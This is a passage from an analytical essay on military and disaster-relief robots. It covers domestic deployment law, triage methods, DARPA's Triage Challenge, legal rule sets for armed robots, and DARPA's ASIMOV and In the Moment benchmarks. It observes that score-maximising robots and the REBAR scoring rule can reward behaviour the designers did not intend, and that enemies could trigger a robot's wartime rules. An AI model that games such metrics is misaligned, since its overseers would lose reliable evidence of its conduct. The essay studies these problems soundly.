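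The Supreme Court considered a similar deployment near Chicago in *Trump v. Illinois*. Trump had used a statute that lets a president call up the Guard if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. On 23 December 2025, the court voted six to three against letting the deployment go ahead while the case continued. It held that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not civilian officers. The president would therefore first need legal authority to enforce the law with the regular military, and the government had not identified any. Eight days later, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, where another judge had blocked a deployment in November.

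The president always commands the local National Guard in Washington, D.C. A judge ruled the Guard deployment there unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue into 2026 while considering the case. About 350 Guard members began patrolling New Orleans on 30 December 2025 at the governor's request, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply to them.

Trump's own language moved further towards combat. In September 2025 he told senior officers they should use some dangerous American cities as "training grounds" for the military.

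An engineer could fairly easily turn Breyer's list of forbidden tasks into prohibitions for a robot. The disputed exception is harder to turn into a rule, because "protect this building" might mean standing at the door or closing the street three blocks away. Relief work can expand in the same way. If soldiers send a robot to guard a water truck and a crowd gathers, the robot has to either do nothing or do something close to policing.

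### Germany's limits

Germany's armed forces may act at home only where the constitution, the Basic Law, expressly permits it. Under Article 35, a state may ask for soldiers after a natural disaster or an especially serious accident, and the federal government may send them if more than one state is in danger. Soldiers cleared roads and built temporary bridges after the 2021 floods in the Ahr valley.

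In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat its innocent passengers as mere objects and so violate their human dignity, even if they had only minutes to live. In 2012 it ruled that the armed forces may use military weapons at home as a last resort in a catastrophe, but that violence by demonstrators does not by itself count as one.

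The 2006 ruling could restrict even an unarmed robot. Suppose that a rescue robot can reach three people in the rubble only by crossing a slab and crushing a fourth person beneath it. Software designed to save the most lives would send it across. Under the court's reasoning, the state could hardly approve such an instruction in advance, although it could let the robot choose which of two people to reach first. The US Supreme Court has issued no equally direct ruling.

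### Which voice to follow

In his interview with Stacey, Malle gives the example of a child's voice and an older adult's coming from the rubble. The robot can often try to reach both people instead of choosing between their lives, and then the order in which it tries matters.

Suppose the robot needs 10 minutes to reach the older adult and 40 to reach the child, whichever it goes to first. Each person starts with a 90 per cent chance of survival, which falls by one percentage point for every minute they wait.

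| | Older adult's chance | Child's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult first | 80% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Child first | 40% | 50% | 0.9 |

Going to the child first raises the child's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers the adult's by 40. If the child's life counts *w* times as much as the adult's, the robot should go to the child first only when 0.1 × *w* > 0.4, or *w* > 4. Few people who favour children would favour them that much. These numbers are invented, but a short detour to a nearby person often lowers the other person's chance only slightly, so the robot may not need an exact weight for age.

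This assumes that the robot has accurate information about both people's chances. In practice it detects only their voices, and the louder one may belong to the less badly injured person. Medics have a procedure for this problem.

### Triage, step by step

Triage means quickly assessing patients to decide who needs care first, as DARPA defines it. One of the most widely taught methods in the United States is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed in 1983. It takes less than a minute per person:

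1. The medic calls out that anyone who can walk should go to a certain spot. Those who do are green, and wait.
2. The medic checks whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, the medic opens the airway. A person who then starts to breathe is red, meaning immediate treatment, and one who doesn't is black, meaning dead or beyond help.
3. Anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
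4. Anyone with no pulse at the wrist is red. Some medics instead press a fingernail and check whether its colour returns within two seconds.
5. Anyone who can't follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", is red. Everyone else is yellow, and can wait a while.

Medics stop to control heavy bleeding but otherwise keep moving. A child in the rubble who answers questions and breathes normally would probably be tagged yellow. An older adult who called out ten minutes ago and has since gone quiet may be tagged red.

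START involves moral choices as well as medical ones. A medic with only one patient, whose heart has stopped, would normally attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation, but under START the medic leaves such a patient to save others. The method ignores age, rank, wealth and blame, so the driver who caused a crash may get treatment before his victims. It doesn't rank people within a colour, so a medic with three red patients has to choose between them some other way. The opening call also works badly for people who are deaf or don't speak the language, or for a father who can walk but won't leave his son.

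JumpSTART, a version for children, adds a step. If a child is not breathing but has a pulse, the medic gives five rescue breaths before giving up, because children more often stop breathing before their hearts fail. An adult in the same state gets a black tag, so the procedure does use age, though for a medical reason. An engineer who told a robot to "ignore age" would have to decide whether that instruction covers this step.

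### How battlefield triage differs

Military medics use a category called "expectant" for people who are alive but whose wounds would take too much time or too many supplies to treat. These patients get pain relief, and treatment later if time and supplies allow. Some civilian triage methods have the same category, but medics in a city can usually hope for more ambulances, while a unit cut off in the mountains can't.

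The US military's handbook *Emergency War Surgery* has listed returning as many fighters as possible to combat among the goals of combat medicine, alongside saving lives. This goal could lead a medic to treat a lightly wounded soldier first if the wound can be patched up in five minutes. While a unit is under fire, its medic may have to shoot back before treating anyone.

Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. A captured enemy with a severed artery therefore comes before a friendly soldier with a broken wrist. A robot medic that ranked patients by their value to the unit would break this rule even in war, and in a disaster at home, with no enemy to fight, there would not even be a military reason to rank them that way.

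### The DARPA Triage Challenge

From 2023 to 2026, DARPA ran a contest to find out how well drones and ground robots could do this sorting. The robots searched staged disasters, where actors and manikins had fake injuries, and reported what they found. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for the first two events. These were the top five teams in 2025:

| Team | 2024 score | 2025 plane crash | 2025 night ambush | 2025 total |
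|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |

The scoring changed between the years, so 728 does not mean DART became eight times better. The points also don't measure what share of injuries a team got right. They do show that the systems were unreliable at first, since six of the 11 teams in 2024 scored zero in at least two of their three runs. In 2025 the team that led at the plane crash came fourth among these five at night.

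Under the 2025 rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct report on whether a casualty was bleeding severely earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. The penalty was the same for missing severe bleeding as for falsely reporting it. In a real disaster, missing it can kill someone, while a false report wastes a medic's time, which can also be fatal if other people are bleeding. A robot built to maximise this score would treat the two errors as equally bad.

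The finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, overtook DART to win the $1.5 million grand prize, according to *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026). The university's account lists the prizes but no scores. Students from Delhi Technological University, competing as UAS-DTU, won a $300,000 first prize, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported on 16 November 2026.

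Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), a team had to get at least 60 per cent of its first-pass triage decisions right to win the prize for that task. Accuracy of 60 per cent is useful for telling medics where to look first, but far too low for deciding which casualties they should not visit at all.

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The finals ranked such teams against one another, so the results do not show how the same medics would have done without robots.

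### The values in the score

In the last stage of the finals, robots searched for ten minutes before human medics entered. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury would "expire" at a set time unless a medic arrived early enough to treat them. The rules for this stage reflect moral judgments about how much different outcomes matter.

Treating casualties in time made up only 20 per cent of the basic score. Finding people quickly and classifying them quickly made up 25 per cent each, and evacuation made up the rest. Teams whose robots worked without remote control for at least 60 per cent of the run got 15 extra points. If ten casualties would die without treatment, each one a medic reached in time added 2 treatment points, so the autonomy bonus was worth more than the treatment points for seven of them. Those weights are reasonable in a contest meant to advance autonomous technology, but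 nobody should give them to a robot in a real earthquake.

The evacuation rules gave teams no basis for choosing among people in the top group, those who were alive but did not speak or move. Each team had between 4 and 12 seats on the first vehicles and earned points for filling them with people from this group. If six such people needed four seats, the team earned the same score for taking any four. The categories also had no "expectant" group for people unlikely to survive, so a person with a fatal head wound who was still breathing ranked above a confused patient who needed surgery that day. A military surgeon short of blood might well put the confused patient first.

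### Leaving, disobeying and recording

A robot that sorts casualties has to leave each one to assess the next. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…*, Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal in which RoboScout's drones and robot dogs searched a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles. One of the dogs told a bloodied victim to move their arms, took pictures, and then said, "I need to assess others. A medic will be here soon."

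The robot was right to leave, because two medics had about two dozen people to treat and needed to know where all of them were. Its promise that help would come soon was more doubtful. The medics' map would show a red pin for a person in great need and a yellow one for someone who could wait, and a person with a yellow pin could wait a long time. A victim who believed the robot might lie still instead of crawling to a road. It would be more honest for the robot to tell people that it has reported their location but doesn't know when help will come.

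Relief robots will also get instructions that they perhaps shouldn't follow. Lucas describes an uncrewed submarine following a rival's vessel into a marine sanctuary that it isn't allowed to enter. Its designers can program it to ask headquarters for permission and to give up the chase if it gets none. This works at sea because giving up harms nobody. In his interview with Stacey, Malle raised the harder case of a patient who begs a medical robot for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached. The patient will stay in pain if the robot refuses, but more morphine may stop their breathing.

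A robot searching rubble might find a third person just as a fire officer orders it out because an aftershock is likely. The robot should normally obey, since the officer knows about dangers to the rescuers that it can't detect. But it could send that person's location first, which takes a second. Designers can plan for many such conflicts by deciding in advance what the robot must do before it obeys. They could also program it to finish a task that only helps, such as marking a survivor's location, if the radio fails, but forbid it to finish one that could injure someone, such as moving a beam.

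Recording casualties creates a conflict between medical care and privacy. DARPA's rules required an image with every casualty report, and the medic in the Maryland rehearsal called the live pictures "game-changing". Such pictures show people bleeding, half-dressed and unable to object. DARPA's own training data could include faces by accident, so it made teams agree not to identify anyone or share the material.

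People in a flood have less protection from a military camera than they might expect. Federal law lets the defense secretary give police information that the forces collect during normal operations, if it may be relevant to a crime and other laws allow it. A drone that films a roof to count survivors could also film stolen goods or someone immigration officers want. An army could limit this by having the drone send medics only a location and a description of the injuries, with pictures on request, and delete the rest after the rescue. Deleting it would lose some evidence of crimes, but people who expect the footage to reach the police may hide when they hear the drone, and then rescuers won't find them.

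## Moving one machine between theatres

An army that buys a four-legged robot to search flooded houses will probably want to use it elsewhere too. A month later, it could send the robot to war with the same cameras and software. The robot could also end up in a war without being moved, if gunmen attack the relief mission. In either case, someone has to establish which body of law applies before deciding which rules the robot should follow.

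### When a disturbance becomes an armed conflict

The ICRC points out that humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict, while human-rights law applies in both peace and war. The law-enforcement standard governs the use of force in any violence below the level of an armed conflict, however serious.

An armed conflict between states generally begins as soon as one uses armed force against the other. Inside a country, the test is whether the armed group is organised enough to be a party to one and whether the fighting is intense enough. If looters shoot at a relief convoy to steal its generators, they are committing a crime, and the robot stays under the law-enforcement standard. If a rebel force that has fought the army for months ambushes the convoy, the law of armed conflict applies. A new militia's first attack is harder to classify, and lawyers may agree only weeks later that the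 violence had become an armed conflict.

Even then, the law-enforcement standard still applies to some of what soldiers do, because soldiers in a war also face riots and arrest thieves. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013) describes a meeting the ICRC held in Geneva in January 2012, where 22 experts from 16 countries tried to separate the two bodies of law. It records the experts' debate, not the ICRC's own position.

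They disagreed most about a rebel fighter asleep at home with his family, in an area the government controls. A small majority thought the army could lawfully attack him, as long as it respected proportionality and took precautions. This majority treated the law of armed conflict as the *lex specialis*, the more specific law that takes priority over a general one. A minority thought soldiers should arrest him if they could, because he was alone and doing nothing hostile. Most of those who considered an attack lawful added that a reasonable commander would probably try to capture him anyway, for his intelligence value and to keep the public's support. Programming a robot with only the majority's legal view would leave out these practical reasons for capture.

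Many of the experts thought the main test was the status, function or conduct of the person facing the soldiers. The vast majority rejected the idea that wartime rules should apply only inside a "conflict zone". They asked who would draw its boundary, and whether fighters would operate from outside it.

Both bodies of law can apply in one street, because the test is about people rather than places. In another of the meeting's cases, fighters with rifles hide in a crowd of stone-throwers. Nearly all the experts agreed that wartime rules cover the fighters and law-enforcement rules cover the rioters. But many doubted that soldiers could tell them apart, so in practice they favoured an escalation of force for the whole scene, starting with warnings. The experts reached the same answer for a car that speeds towards a checkpoint when nobody knows who is inside.

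States also dispute whether human-rights law binds their forces abroad. The United States is among those that have resisted the idea, so two allies could send robots to the same post under different legal obligations.

### One person in four places

Suppose the robot carries a gun in every theatre, although few armies would want it armed after an earthquake. Its camera detects a person walking towards it with a long metal object.

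| Setting | Rules that apply | What they permit | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake at home | law-enforcement standard | talking to the person and offering help, but no force | people carry crowbars to rubble, and nothing suggests a threat to life |
| Riot at home | law-enforcement standard | warning, backing away and calling the police; lethal force only if the person is about to kill or badly injure someone and nothing gentler will work | even a violent rioter is not a lawful target by status |
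| Peacekeeping post | the mission's mandate and rules of engagement, usually with human-rights law | a challenge and a warning; lethal force as a last resort to defend the peacekeepers or people the mandate protects | the mandate limits the purposes of force, and nobody is a target by status unless the peacekeepers have become a party to an armed conflict |
| Front line | law of armed conflict and rules of engagement | an attack on an identified enemy combatant, or on a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | combatants are targets by status unless they are surrendering or out of the fight, but in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian |

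In all of these places, knowing that someone is holding a metal object helps very little in deciding whether force against them is lawful. At the front line, an enemy soldier with a shovel is a lawful target, but a farmer with a length of pipe is not. During a riot, the pipe matters if the person holding it is about to hit someone on the head.

The table also simplifies the riot. In the United States, federal troops may have no authority to police it, in which case the robot shouldn't be facing the crowd. If the riot happens during a civil war, the person could be a fighter, and the army would have to consider both bodies of law.

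### Rule sets that a human loads

Gaggioli describes a 2009 Colombian armed forces manual that uses cards to tell human soldiers which law to follow, blue for law enforcement and red for combat. A battalion commander chooses the card after consulting legal advisers. Red is normal in parts of the jungle where only fighters are present. In populated areas, or where the enemy is weak, the commander may choose blue even against fighters.

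Advising on this choice has been one of the main duties of Colombia's military lawyers, according to The JAG Reporter's *New Operations Law Training for a New Chapter in Colombian History*. An army could divide the work the same way for robots, with a commander taking legal advice and then sending a message with the name of the rule set, the area, the start and end times, and a code to prove who sent it. In a similar example from Lundgren and Wood, human overseers switch armed drones from reconnaissance to "reconnaissance and strike" during a mission.

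This makes one person clearly responsible for the change, but that person can be late, make a mistake or forget. A robot could come home from a war with the red rules still loaded. Giving those rules an end time would help, as long as the robot then falls back on suitable ones.

A more basic problem is that one card covers everybody in the area. Gaggioli notes that the Colombian system seems to be based on the assumption that the two bodies of law do not apply at the same time, so it is poorly suited to a riot with fighters in the crowd. The red card has no proper procedure for dealing with people throwing stones, and the blue card may give a fighter who isn't firing more protection than the law requires.

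### One rule set with conditions

In October 2011 Colombia's defence ministry set up a committee to review its strategy against armed groups, and some members wanted to replace the cards with a single set of rules. Under the proposed rules, soldiers could use force in self-defence, would follow an escalation of force, and could use lethal force immediately against a military objective.

For a robot, this would become an "unless" rule:

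warn the person and use the least force that works, unless an armed conflict exists and the person is an identified fighter, in which case apply the wartime rules

Software can check each person separately, so it can apply different rules to a fighter and to the rioter standing next to him. Humans would supply the legal facts, such as whether an armed conflict exists and which groups are parties to it, and sensors would supply the facts about each person. Senior officials would approve the rules in advance, and an authorised commander would update the legal facts.

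The weak point is deciding who counts as a "fighter". If the software wrongly classifies a stone-thrower as one, the robot skips the warnings that would have given him a chance to drop the stone. Gaggioli's experts saw the same difficulty with criminal gangs. A gang member collecting protection money can look like a rebel collecting "taxes", but only the rebel may be a lawful target by status.

The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Some of these combinations are impossible, but engineers have to work out which ones and test the rest.

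### A machine that infers its context

A robot could also work out the context itself from uniforms, gunfire, damaged buildings, radio traffic and its position on a map, much as in the 2014 project's norm networks. It could then respond to an attack even if the enemy had jammed its radio. But the officials who approved the software would have authorised every change of rules in advance, without knowing where or why it would occur.

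Occasional errors would add up. If the software checked the context once a minute and wrongly detected a war in one check out of 1,000, the robot would switch to wartime rules by mistake about 14 times in the 14,400 minutes of a ten-day relief mission. Engineers could require ten matching results in a row, which would remove most random errors. This would help much less with errors that persist from one check to the next, such as mistaking a street knocked down by an earthquake for one that was shelled.

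A robot would need more than perfect vision to apply the legal test, because the test depends on facts a camera can't record, such as how an armed group is organised, how intense the fighting has been across the region, and what a peacekeeping mandate permits. An enemy could also manipulate the robot by firing a few shots near a relief convoy, which might switch it to wartime rules and make it more dangerous to residents.

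Lundgren and Wood argue that systems which learn in the field and may alter their own program almost certainly could not go through the testing that weapons require. This is a strong objection to a robot that invents new rules for a new place, but it does not rule out a robot with fixed software that only recognises contexts, since engineers could test it before use.

The software would be safer if it used its inference only to hold fire or call for help. A human would still have to declare an armed conflict before wartime permissions applied. A single set of conditional rules could then govern how the machine treats each person in the scene.

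### What counts as the strictest default

A robot needs default rules for when its orders expire, contradict each other or never arrive. The obvious choice is the strictest set, which for firing a gun is usually the law-enforcement standard.

But neither body of law is stricter on every point. Police may use expanding bullets, which flatten or open up inside the body, and riot control agents such as tear gas. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016), these are the only weapons and ammunition used in law enforcement that the rules on hostilities explicitly prohibit. A robot that followed police rules in a war might use tear gas against enemy soldiers, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a method of warfare.

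Some of Gaggioli's experts thought that if soldiers at the checkpoint are unsure who is in a speeding car, the rules on hostilities forbid any force, whereas law-enforcement rules may allow some force to stop even a civilian. Engineers would have to choose a default for each weapon and each kind of action. For tear gas, the default could be to keep it locked until a human confirms that the task is law enforcement.

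A strict default can still require action. Under the law-enforcement standard, the authorities have a duty to protect people from life-threatening violence. If the robot backs away while one man beats another to death, its owners may have failed in that duty even though the robot hurt nobody.

### The danger to troops

The main objection to strict defaults is that they could get soldiers killed. Suppose a robot is guarding a patrol when its orders expire and the enemy is jamming its radio. It detects enemy soldiers moving into position for an ambush. Under wartime rules it could fire at once, but under the default it might have to wait until they were about to attack. Colombian soldiers similarly complained that the blue cards left them too little room to fight the enemy.

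The default partly answers this objection because it still permits lethal force when it is most urgent. Many of Gaggioli's experts noted that a fighter who is an imminent threat to life can be a lawful target under either body of law, provided soldiers have taken the required precautions. The robot could therefore fire at a gunman shooting at rescuers before anyone has decided whether the attack started a war. The choice of law matters more for the gunman's companion asleep in a nearby van, who poses no imminent threat.

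Restraint can also make troops safer over time. Richard Gross, a US Army colonel and former chief legal adviser to the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told the meeting that lawful airstrikes on buildings from which insurgents had fired often turned local people against the coalition. He called the result "insurgent math", in which killing two insurgents creates ten more because their families and neighbours take up arms.

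That argument does little to help a patrol that walks into an ambush. In open combat the objection is right, and a default that ignored it would be bad. The army can deal with much of the problem before the patrol leaves by loading the wartime rules with an end time well after the patrol is due back. Jamming alone would then not trigger the default. This creates some risk if a ceasefire begins early, which the commander has to weigh against the danger to the patrol.

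### Location locks and records

A location lock disables a robot's gun outside an area that a commander has set. It could prevent a shooting if someone moved the robot from a war to flood relief and forgot to change its rules. However, an enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals that the lock relies on, and the lock would disable the gun if fighting moved outside the set area.

The lock should also be able to block fire but not to authorize it. A shopkeeper doesn't become a lawful target because the front line has moved past his shop, so entering an area shouldn't automatically switch on the wartime rules. If it did, the robot would be using the conflict-zone test that nearly all the experts rejected.

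Every change of rules needs a record of who ordered it, when, on what legal advice, and whether the robot confirmed it. Colombia offers a partial precedent. Its military keeps attack plans secret until the operation is over, then publishes some of them, which can help commanders defend themselves in court.

How much a robot should record depends on the investigation that may follow. The law of armed conflict does not require an investigation into every death, but human-rights bodies expect an effective one at least whenever someone alleges an unlawful killing. A robot that kept fewer records under wartime rules might leave too little evidence if a court later decided that the law-enforcement standard had applied. It should therefore keep the fuller record in every theatre.

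The army should also store a copy outside the unit that used the robot. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), a case about British forces in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights found fault with an investigation because the investigators were not operationally independent of the military chain of command.

### Reviewing and testing the robot again

Lucas's proposed test compares a machine with humans "under similar circumstances", so a robot's passing on a battlefield does not show that it would pass in a flooded city. The earlier example of one classifier used in two places shows why, since most of the people it flagged in the town were civilians.

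Lawyers also need to review a robot again when its job changes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers could argue about whether an existing robot with a different job counts as a new weapon. But if they reviewed only its battlefield uses, they probably did not consider whether it could give a suspect time to surrender.

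Sometimes the equipment has to change too. In *Hamiyet Kaplan and others v. Turkey* (2005), a police raid turned into a gunfight with armed members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The European Court found a violation of the right to life, partly because the security forces had no non-lethal weapons and no training in non-lethal arrest. It faulted their preparation rather than the shooting itself. A government that sent a robot with only a machine gun to police a riot could face the same criticism, even if each shot was necessary when fired.

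The new tests should include local people. Gaggioli's experts advised armies to ask residents which signs would make them stop at a checkpoint. Engineers could also ask residents about the robot's lights, gestures and spoken warnings, then check whether residents understand these signals in the dark or from inside a noisy car.

An earthquake leaves little time for any of this. The army can test the robot's rescue functions at home before a disaster happens, and remove the gun before sending the robot out.

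## Testing whether a machine keeps to its values

Before an army gives its robot a new job, it needs to find out whether the robot will follow the rules for that job. Engineers usually test software on examples with known answers and count how many it gets right. That works for recognising tanks, because people can check whether the picture showed a tank, but moral choices are harder to score.

Testing is hard partly because people often disagree about the right answer. When DARPA (2022) launched a programme on difficult decisions, its manager, Matt Turek, said that conventional tests need "human agreement to create ground-truth data". If two experienced medics would send the same robot to different patients, neither choice can be used as the correct answer in a test.

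The rare cases that matter most also have little effect on an average score. If the checkpoint robot wrongly fires on ten of 10,000 cars and handles the rest correctly, it scores 99.9 per cent. Rare errors also take many trials to find. A robot that makes no mistakes in 1,000 random trials could still have an error rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it wrongly fires on fewer than one car in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a wrongful shot.

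A simulator can run that many trials, but only of situations that someone has thought to include. Those situations would also have to occur in the same proportions as in real life, and nobody knows how many drivers at a particular checkpoint will have failed brakes.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (January 2024) invited companies and universities to design better tests for autonomous weapons. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction explores how simple laws for robots fail. The programme does not build weapons or the software that runs them.

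ASIMOV is meant to measure both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a weapon is to act in it. A test needs both, because flying a drone over an empty desert shows very little about whether it would spare bystanders. DARPA took the idea from technology readiness levels, a 1970s scale for how mature a technology is. It proposed similar "autonomy readiness levels" for each of the Pentagon's five AI principles, so a weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

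Contractors break each principle into attributes, then behaviours, then "observables", which are things a computer can record during a test, such as whether the weapon checked the no-strike list, estimated the damage to its surroundings, or could switch to another target. Developers also have to let testers read the software's intermediate steps. This is a good requirement because a drone that holds fire after detecting a child looks the same from the outside as one that has lost track of its target.

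DARPA chose weapons because it considered lethal decisions the hardest test. That is a doubtful reason to expect the method to work for other machines, because a robot medic deciding whether to leave one patient for another faces a different problem from a drone's, not an easier version of it.

The contractors' software generates the scenarios and makes them harder step by step, for example by adding people, cutting communications or changing the rules of engagement. The second year was to bring in perfidy, in which fighters pretend to be civilians or to surrender so that they can attack. DARPA set these targets for the benchmarks themselves:

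| Measure | What it means | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of scenarios that the benchmark can score accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | share of slightly altered trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | how far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | none | to be agreed |

A target of 68 per cent would allow the wrong readiness level in almost a third of the altered trials. The targets also depend on somebody knowing the correct level, so the problem of disputed answers remains. None of them requires evidence that a weapon with a high readiness level behaves better in the field. DARPA planned to compare simulated and real sensor data in the second year, but that would check the images rather than the weapon's conduct.

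DARPA (2024) named seven contractors in December of that year: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The company planned to represent scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and use them to calculate a difficulty rating, according to Content Engine's *CoVar Awarded DARPA Contract to Define Ethical Standards for Future Autonomous Systems*. The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

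The New Republic reports that DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. A philosopher from a rejected team told the magazine it was absurd to pay Raytheon, now RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control replied that contractors decide such things anyway. The criticism is fair, since a company that helps write a test has an interest in making it one its own products can pass. DARPA's main protection against this is a separate government team that checks the benchmarks.

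The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

### What "military operational values" settles

DARPA defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities "that are considered important" and that guide military personnel during operations. The definition doesn't specify who considers them important. The rest of the solicitation narrows the values to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can list. Duality AI (2025), a simulation company that works with CoVar and Kitware, calls them established US military values.

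A "key facet" of the programme is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. This makes it fairly clear that the values that count are those of the US armed forces, as a commander applies them to a particular mission.

Taking the commander's intent into account has a practical benefit. If the checkpoint robot knows it was stationed to keep bombs out of a market, it can stop holding up cars when the market closes at noon, whereas a robot that has only the order to search them will continue until dark.

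But the definition doesn't rank its parts. A commander may want a road open by dawn for a convoy, while the rules of engagement require a search of every car. The law has to come first, but within the law the benchmark's designers must decide whether the fast robot or the thorough one passes. They would be making a choice about values, and the commander may not know they had made it.

The driver's values count only if doctrine or the commander already takes them into account. ASIMOV has an ethics advisory group to bring in views from outside military values. Its members can comment on the scenarios and review the results, but they do not control the scores. A weapon could therefore reach a high readiness level by carrying out a lawful intent that the people of the town hate.

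### A first benchmark and its results

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) sets out a benchmark that almost certainly comes from this programme, although the paper doesn't name the programme. DARPA paid for the work, several of the researchers are at Kitware, Duality AI's simulator runs the tests, and the terms match those of the solicitation. The benchmark divides the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables.

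Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scenario. For recognising vehicles from a drone, a table gives ratings for the light, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude, and the lowest rating sets the difficulty. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from midday, has a difficulty of only 20 if there is hardly any rain. This cautious rule stops a developer from claiming that a drone can handle storms after a test in dry weather.

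These ratings may not measure *ethical* difficulty. Rain makes it harder to see who is on a road, but no harder to decide what to do about them. A clear view of a gunman in a school doorway would count as easy in this table, even though deciding whether to fire could be ethically hard.

The benchmark combines scores in an odder way, which can give a drone a higher score for failing an easy observable. A drone that passes an observable scores that observable's difficulty, and its score for a group is the lowest among those it passed. The software reports the share of passes separately, as "confidence". In one example, a drone faces three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. It passes all three in the first run and scores 30. In the second run it fails the easiest and scores 50. Its final score is the average, 40, with 83 per cent confidence. If it had passed everything twice, it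 would have scored 30.

Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, and anyone who reads both numbers will notice the failure. But an official who saw only the readiness levels would prefer the drone that failed.

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simple search drone in 215 simulated set-ups, which varied the direction of approach, the target's concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone had to find and report targets such as a mobile radar. It was good at recognising civilians, enemies and other objects, and usually completed its mission. However, it did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilians, even in the easier set-ups. They conclude that nobody should use the drone where bystanders are likely.

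This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test of recognition and mission success alone. The failure was also rather easy to detect, because the drone's conditions for acting on a target, as the paper lists them, concern how confident it is in identifying the object and do not mention bystanders. The benchmark therefore seems to have detected a missing rule, but it has not yet been shown to detect a drone that has the rule and misapplies it.

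### Matching a chosen medic

In the Moment, the DARPA programme that Turek launched in 2022, measures how closely software's choices match those of a particular person, usually a medic doing triage, so it does not need a single right answer. The company CACI International runs the evaluation, according to DARPA (2023).

The researchers began by looking for traits that lead experts to different decisions. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), they took attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, then wrote scenarios in which each answer shows a high or low level of an attribute. The evaluation team later settled on four, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define:

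- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients with ties to their own unit
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when treating patients in danger
- search or stay, or how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones they have found

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams measured such traits. Participants made a series of hard choices, each meant to bring out one attribute. Software turned each person's answers into a curve showing how often and how strongly they leaned each way. It then compared this curve with the AI's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two curves are identical and grows as they differ.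 An accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but the team asked fewer and used statistics to estimate the rest of the curve.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a way to make an AI match a person's profile. A language model rates each option on an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the person's own level. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two patients, a thief and someone who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and an unadjusted model treats him first. When instructed to value moral merit highly, the model treats the other patient.

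A medic might have a merit focus of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates treating the thief first at 0.2 and treating the other patient first at 0.9, the ratings differ from the medic's level by 0.6 and 0.1. The software chooses to treat the other patient first because that rating is closer. These numbers are invented.

McVay and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The adjusted AI matched its targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes. When participants had to choose which of the two they would hand decisions to, they chose the adjusted AI 85 per cent of the time. That meets the goal for the programme's second phase, which Kitware says was raised from 60 per cent.

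When participants had to pick an AI, they preferred the one whose decisions were more like their own. They also trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to theirs, but this link was much weaker. The correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, which account for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust, so trust depended mostly on other things.

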